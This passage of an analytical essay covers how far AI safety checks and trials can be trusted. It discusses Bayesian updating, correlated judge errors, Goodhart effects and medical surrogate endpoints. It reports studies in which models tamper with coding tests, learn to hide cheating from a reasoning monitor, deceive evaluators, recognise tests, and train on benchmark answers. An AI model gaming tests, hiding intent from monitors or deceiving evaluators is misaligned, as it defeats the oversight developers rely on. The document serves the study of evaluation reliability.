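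The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the original authors' but gave them up after weak tests on small datasets. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and they left more than half of the money for running the model unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

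Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. If they were a random sample, two failures in two attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to 78% at the 95% confidence level, by the same calculation as for METR's longest tasks. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approaches. But their verdict is consistent with the logs, where one can see how the agents reached weak conclusions, and with the agents' own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance.

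The results don't rule out a large speed-up of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving well-defined scores. If engineering takes up most of a researcher's week, an agent that does all of it could speed up research considerably even if it produces no good research ideas.

### When effects run ahead of the scores

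Real effects can also be larger than people would expect from test scores. In the most serious known case, a model whose abilities OpenAI had underestimated broke into Hugging Face. The evidence for this effect is the break-in itself, so no trial was needed to establish it.

AI research offers a less certain example. PostTrainBench measures how well agents can improve a small language model after its initial training. Clark reported in *ImportAI 449* that the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for human teams. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with this kind of training for a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Someone relying on the earlier score would probably have expected less benefit.

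However, GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the model that scored 23.2%, and scores had been rising fast, from 9.9% in September 2025. The gap may therefore come from an outdated score rather than a test that missed an existing ability. Agents had also cheated on PostTrainBench, for example by training on the test questions, which would make scores too high. The reported success also comes from the company that sells the model. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes and that the size of those contributions is hard to assess.

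Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents at OpenAI put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work. The Decoder adds that the company's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development cycle. Both facts show that researchers find agents worth using, but neither measures how much of the agents' work is useful, because a user may throw away something an agent spent days on.

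eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, produced 1,320 designs for small proteins meant to attach to 15 targets. Independent laboratories confirmed that some of them worked. The experiment shows that a model's ability on computer-based tasks can lead to physical results when skilled people carry out its instructions. It doesn't measure what a beginner could do, because professionals did the laboratory work.

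### How long a null result lasts

A null result, meaning no significant effect was found, applies to the particular models, users and tasks studied. Four new frontier models came out during the biology trial, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after it ended. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter most for real risks, so a newer model may differ from those in the trial on those tasks.

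How quickly the result goes out of date depends on why the models helped so little. If beginners mainly lacked manual skill, better advice would change little, and the result could hold for years. If they failed because models chose the wrong DNA pieces, the result may already be out of date. If the trial was too small, it did not show that the models had no effect. In the reanalysis, wrong advice is a substantial part of the explanation for the DNA assembly failures, so relying on the 2025 result for models released in late 2026 would be unwise.

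The trial included Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released with ASL-3 safeguards. The trial is evidence that the help was modest, and METR reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the results. But Anthropic's rule was to act unless it could rule out the danger, and a confidence interval that reaches 2.62 does not rule it out. Anthropic also could not have used the result, because the trial began a month after the company activated the safeguards.

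The trial casts more doubt on the tests than on the threshold, since its results don't change how much help society can tolerate. If beating experts on written questions turns out to be a poor predictor of how much a model helps beginners, developers should change the tests or give them less weight.

Laboratory success is also only a stand-in for an attack, as lower blood pressure is for fewer strokes in medical trials. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold effect in a future trial with only twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

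One of the organisers, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict real effects. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark cost. But it took a team of four more than a year, and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Under the proposal, a company would release a model based on quick tests and tighten its safeguards if a later trial found a problem. This works only for models that stay on the company's own servers.

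## How much a pass or a fail should change one's belief

Trials like the one in biology can show how often a quick test is wrong. How much a single pass or fail should change one's belief depends on those error rates and on how common dangerous models are.

### The arithmetic of one check

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a check flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. For 1,000 models, the results are:

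| | Dangerous | Safe | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
| Check fails | 90 | 180 | 33% |

A pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 1.4%, and a fail raises it to 33%. The check catches nearly all dangerous models, but two out of three models that fail are safe, because there are nine times as many safe models as dangerous ones.

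The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the check, the odds of danger are 1 to 9. A dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing and a safe one has an 80% chance, so a pass divides the odds by 8, giving 1 to 72. Their chances of failing are 90% and 20%, so a fail multiplies the odds by 4.5, giving 1 to 2. These factors depend only on the check, but the final odds also depend on the starting odds. If half of all models were dangerous, a pass would leave an 11% probability of danger. If 1% were, a fail would raise the probability to only 4.3%.

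Nobody knows these numbers for any real check of catastrophic danger, and the detection rate is easy to overestimate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, such a model has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers. If all dangerous models were like this, a clean result would lower the probability of danger only from 10% to 7.5%, even if safe models always passed. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest benchmark reviewed, the probability would fall to 1.3%.

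More tests help only if dangerous models sometimes misbehave in them. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned before testing and then passes 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances, the probability that the assistant is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000.

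A misaligned assistant that always recognises tests can pass them all, so a pass leaves the probability of misalignment at 50%. If it can never recognise them and gains only from misbehaving in use, its best strategy is to misbehave in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to 27%. The test record is the same in both cases, so the difference in probability comes entirely from what is assumed about the assistant.

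### When two checks share their flaws

If a model passes two independent checks like the one in the example, each pass divides the odds of danger by 8, which brings them to 1 to 576, a probability of about 0.2%. The second check also adds false alarms, since 324 of the 900 safe models now fail at least one check, up from 180.

If the two checks share every flaw, the second repeats the first's result, and the probability stays at 1.4%. Real checks usually share some flaws but not all. Suppose the second catches half of the dangerous models that the first missed, and its false alarms are independent of the first's. Five dangerous and 576 safe models then pass both, so the probability that a model passing both is dangerous is 0.9%.

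*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the chance of disaster can depend on whether protections fail independently. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and a disaster requires all of them to fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI safe against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three methods that are easy to use with current models (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having weaker supervisors train stronger models) were all vulnerable to the same five conditions, including models that learn to deceive early in training. The comparison rests on Dung and Mai's judgement, and they call it exploratory.

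For AI systems that judge other AI systems, researchers have measured the overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they provide about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges based on small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate on the main benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

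Choosing judges from different companies barely helped in this experiment. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, so the benefit may depend on the models and tasks. It also found that more accurate models share more errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

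A diverse panel can be less accurate than a few strong judges. Hossain and colleagues combined 11 strong and weak judges into a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. A developer can reasonably prefer the three, as long as it doesn't count their agreement as three separate confirmations.

### What optimization does to a check

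The error rates of a check can change once people start trying to pass it. Suppose training or selection cuts the detection rate in the example from 90% to 50%, while safe models pass as often as before. Then 50 dangerous models pass along with 720 safe ones, and the probability that a passing model is dangerous rises from 1.4% to 6.5%. If detection fell to 20%, dangerous and safe models would pass equally often, so a pass would not change the probability of danger at all.

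This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a developer retrains a model slightly after each fail, up to a total of ten attempts, and each attempt has an independent chance of passing. If the retraining never makes a dangerous model safe, a dangerous model still has a 65% chance of passing at least once. Almost every safe model also passes eventually, and a model that passes has a 6.7% probability of being dangerous.

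Effects of this kind are known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure that stands in for it. They distinguish four variants, shown here with examples from AI safety:

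| Variant | How the measure and the goal come apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | The safest-looking of 50 models owes part of its score to chance |
| Extremal | A relationship seen in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones | A test that worked for weak models fails for models that recognise tests |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing the goal | A developer trains a model on the test questions |
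| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A misaligned model hides its plans from a monitor |

The regressional variant is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but it is the mildest. Suppose a safety score is the sum of a model's true safety and a random error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A developer should then expect a model that scores 3 points above average to be only 1.5 points safer than average. Choosing the model with the highest score is still the best policy, even though it will probably be less safe than its score.

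If very large errors are fairly common, the highest scores may come mostly from errors, and selecting for them then achieves little. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed at the extremes. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which increasing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

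### Models trained against a safety measure

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment on a model learning to write code. The model sometimes cheated by tampering with the tests its code had to pass, and it often stated this plan openly in its reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and flagged such plans. When the researchers penalised the model for flagged reasoning, it cheated somewhat less, but GPT-4o missed almost all the cheating that remained. GPT-4o read only the reasoning, and a monitor that also saw the model's actions might have caught more.

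A second experiment had better results. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to reason about rules against deception before acting. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the training reduced the rate at which o3 withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%, in tests that differed from the training tasks. On conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. That is a 2.2-fold reduction, compared with about 32-fold in the first tests, though the two sets of tests measure different things.

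The difference may be partly due to the models recognising tests. Training made them more aware of being evaluated, and removing such thoughts from their reasoning made them deceive more. But the share of cases in which o3 mentioned being evaluated rose only from 2.3% to 4.5%, which is too little to explain most of the improvement unless the model often recognised tests without mentioning it.

Developers can also train against a safety measure by accident. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some automated graders rewarding its models during training could see the models' reasoning. Its statement, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, reports no clear loss in how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour, but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

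*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern caused by news of the accidental grading. The remaining concern is about effects that OpenAI's measurements could have missed. For example, if a model mentioned a desire for power in one in 1,000 of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while OpenAI's overall score for its reasoning stayed the same. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed warning signs of this kind.

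### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that replace the outcomes patients care about. They save time because, for example, a drug's effect on blood pressure shows up years before its effect on strokes.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known warning. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can develop into a fatal rhythm disturbance. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

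The trial enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded by the surrogate measure. Researchers then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early. After an average of ten months, Journal Watch reports, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

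Extra heartbeats may well have been a sign of danger in untreated patients, but suppressing them did not remove the danger, and the drugs caused harm in some other way. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal Goodhart effect. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom it had not studied.

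In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do. *Informed decision-making* gives his definition: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists the four conditions that researchers usually check:

1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
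2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. Once researchers adjust for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining significant effect on the true outcome.

The last condition requires the surrogate to capture everything the treatment does to the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

The drugs in CAST did not meet this standard, because they affected survival in ways that the extra beats did not reflect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic, since few treatments work through a single measurable path.

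### Applying Prentice's conditions to AI

For an AI safety check, the treatment could be a new kind of safety training, the surrogate a test score, and the true outcome a catastrophe. Developers can easily measure whether the training improves the score. The other three conditions require data on catastrophes, which developers don't have.

A trial could not supply the data. If one deployment in 10,000 ended in catastrophe and the training halved that rate, researchers would need about 470,000 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they could not ethically let the catastrophes happen. If neither group had a catastrophe, condition 4 would appear to hold for any score, because there would be no significant effect left to find.

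Vaccine researchers have a milder version of this problem, because a very effective vaccine leaves few infections to study among the people who receive it. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* adapts Prentice's conditions to this situation and tests the adapted methods in simulations. But unvaccinated people still catch the disease, whereas AI researchers have no comparison group in which catastrophes occur.

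Researchers can, however, test the conditions on lesser harms that happen often enough to count. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested a version of condition 3 by examining whether seven safety benchmarks predict how harmfully models behave after further reinforcement learning. Most did not. The exception measured sycophancy, the tendency to adopt the user's opinion, and it predicted harmful behavior only where models could earn reward by guessing what the user wanted.

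OpenAI's experiment with penalised reasoning can be used to examine condition 4. The surrogate is whether GPT-4o flags the reasoning, and the outcome is whether the model cheats. GPT-4o caught most of the cheating when the reasoning was not penalised, so unflagged reasoning was good evidence of honest work. When the penalty was added, the model cheated without being flagged. How strongly unflagged reasoning indicates honest work therefore depends on the training, which violates condition 4. A developer can run this kind of comparison before using any safety score as a training target.

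Passing a test of whether a score tracks common, mild harms doesn't prove that it captures the risk of catastrophe, because rare, severe harms may arise in different ways. But if the score fails to track even the mild harms, there is little reason to trust it on the severe ones.

### Weighing the two errors

Even a well-understood probability of danger doesn't determine what to do. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model, C the cost of holding back a safe one, and p the probability of danger after the check. On average, releasing the model costs p × L, and holding it back costs (1 − p) × C. Releasing it is better if

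p / (1 − p) < C / L.

In the original example, the odds that a model is unsafe are 1 to 72 after a pass and 1 to 2 after a fail. If L is 20 times C, the limit is 1 to 20, so the developer should release models that pass and hold back those that fail. If L is less than twice C, it should release even models that fail, and if L is more than 72 times C, it should hold back even models that pass. The check can therefore change the decision only when L is between 2 and 72 times C. If optimization has cut detection to 50%, that range narrows to between 3.6 and 14.4 times C, and a developer for whom L is 20 times C should hold back even models that pass.

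Higher stakes require more evidence. Barrett and colleagues note that going from everyday reliability to the reliability of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour. If L is 1,000 times C, two independent passes are not enough, but a third would lower the odds to 1 to 4,608. If the checks shared every flaw, the odds would stay at 1 to 72 however many the model passed.

The rule also shows when many false alarms are worth tolerating. With L at 20 times C, the total costs for 1,000 models, measured in units of C, are:

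| Policy | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Hold everything back | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Follow the check | 10 | 180 | 380 |
| Follow a laxer check | 40 | 45 | 845 |

The laxer check flags 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. It raises a quarter as many false alarms as the stricter one, and most of its alarms are real, but its total loss is more than twice as high because it misses 30 more dangerous models. It would be the better choice only if L were less than 4.5 times C.

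If a fail led only to a follow-up study that cost a tenth of C and was always right, the total cost of using the original check would fall from 380 to 227.

This calculation assumes that people act on every fail, which becomes less likely when dangerous models are rare. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the original check would raise 222 false alarms for every true one. Reviewers who have never seen a true alarm may start releasing models that failed. If they released a random half of the failed models in the example with 10% dangerous models, the released models would include 55 dangerous and 810 safe ones, a dangerous share of 6.4%. That is about as bad as cutting the detection rate to 50%, even though the check would still flag 90% of dangerous models.

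Developers also have a reason to rewrite the check if they pay for the false alarms while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose L is 20 times C for society, but a company expects to bear only a twentieth of the loss. For the company, the two errors are equally bad, so it would gain by releasing even models that fail the check.

A revision can still be an improvement. If a better test halves the false alarms and still catches 90% of dangerous models, the total loss falls from 380 to 290. Moving the pass mark usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Outsiders could tell these cases apart by running the old and new versions on models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous and comparing how many each version catches. No such set of known cases exists for some checks, such as Anthropic's revised threshold for AI research, so outsiders have to judge the revision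 by its reasoning and by who gains from it.
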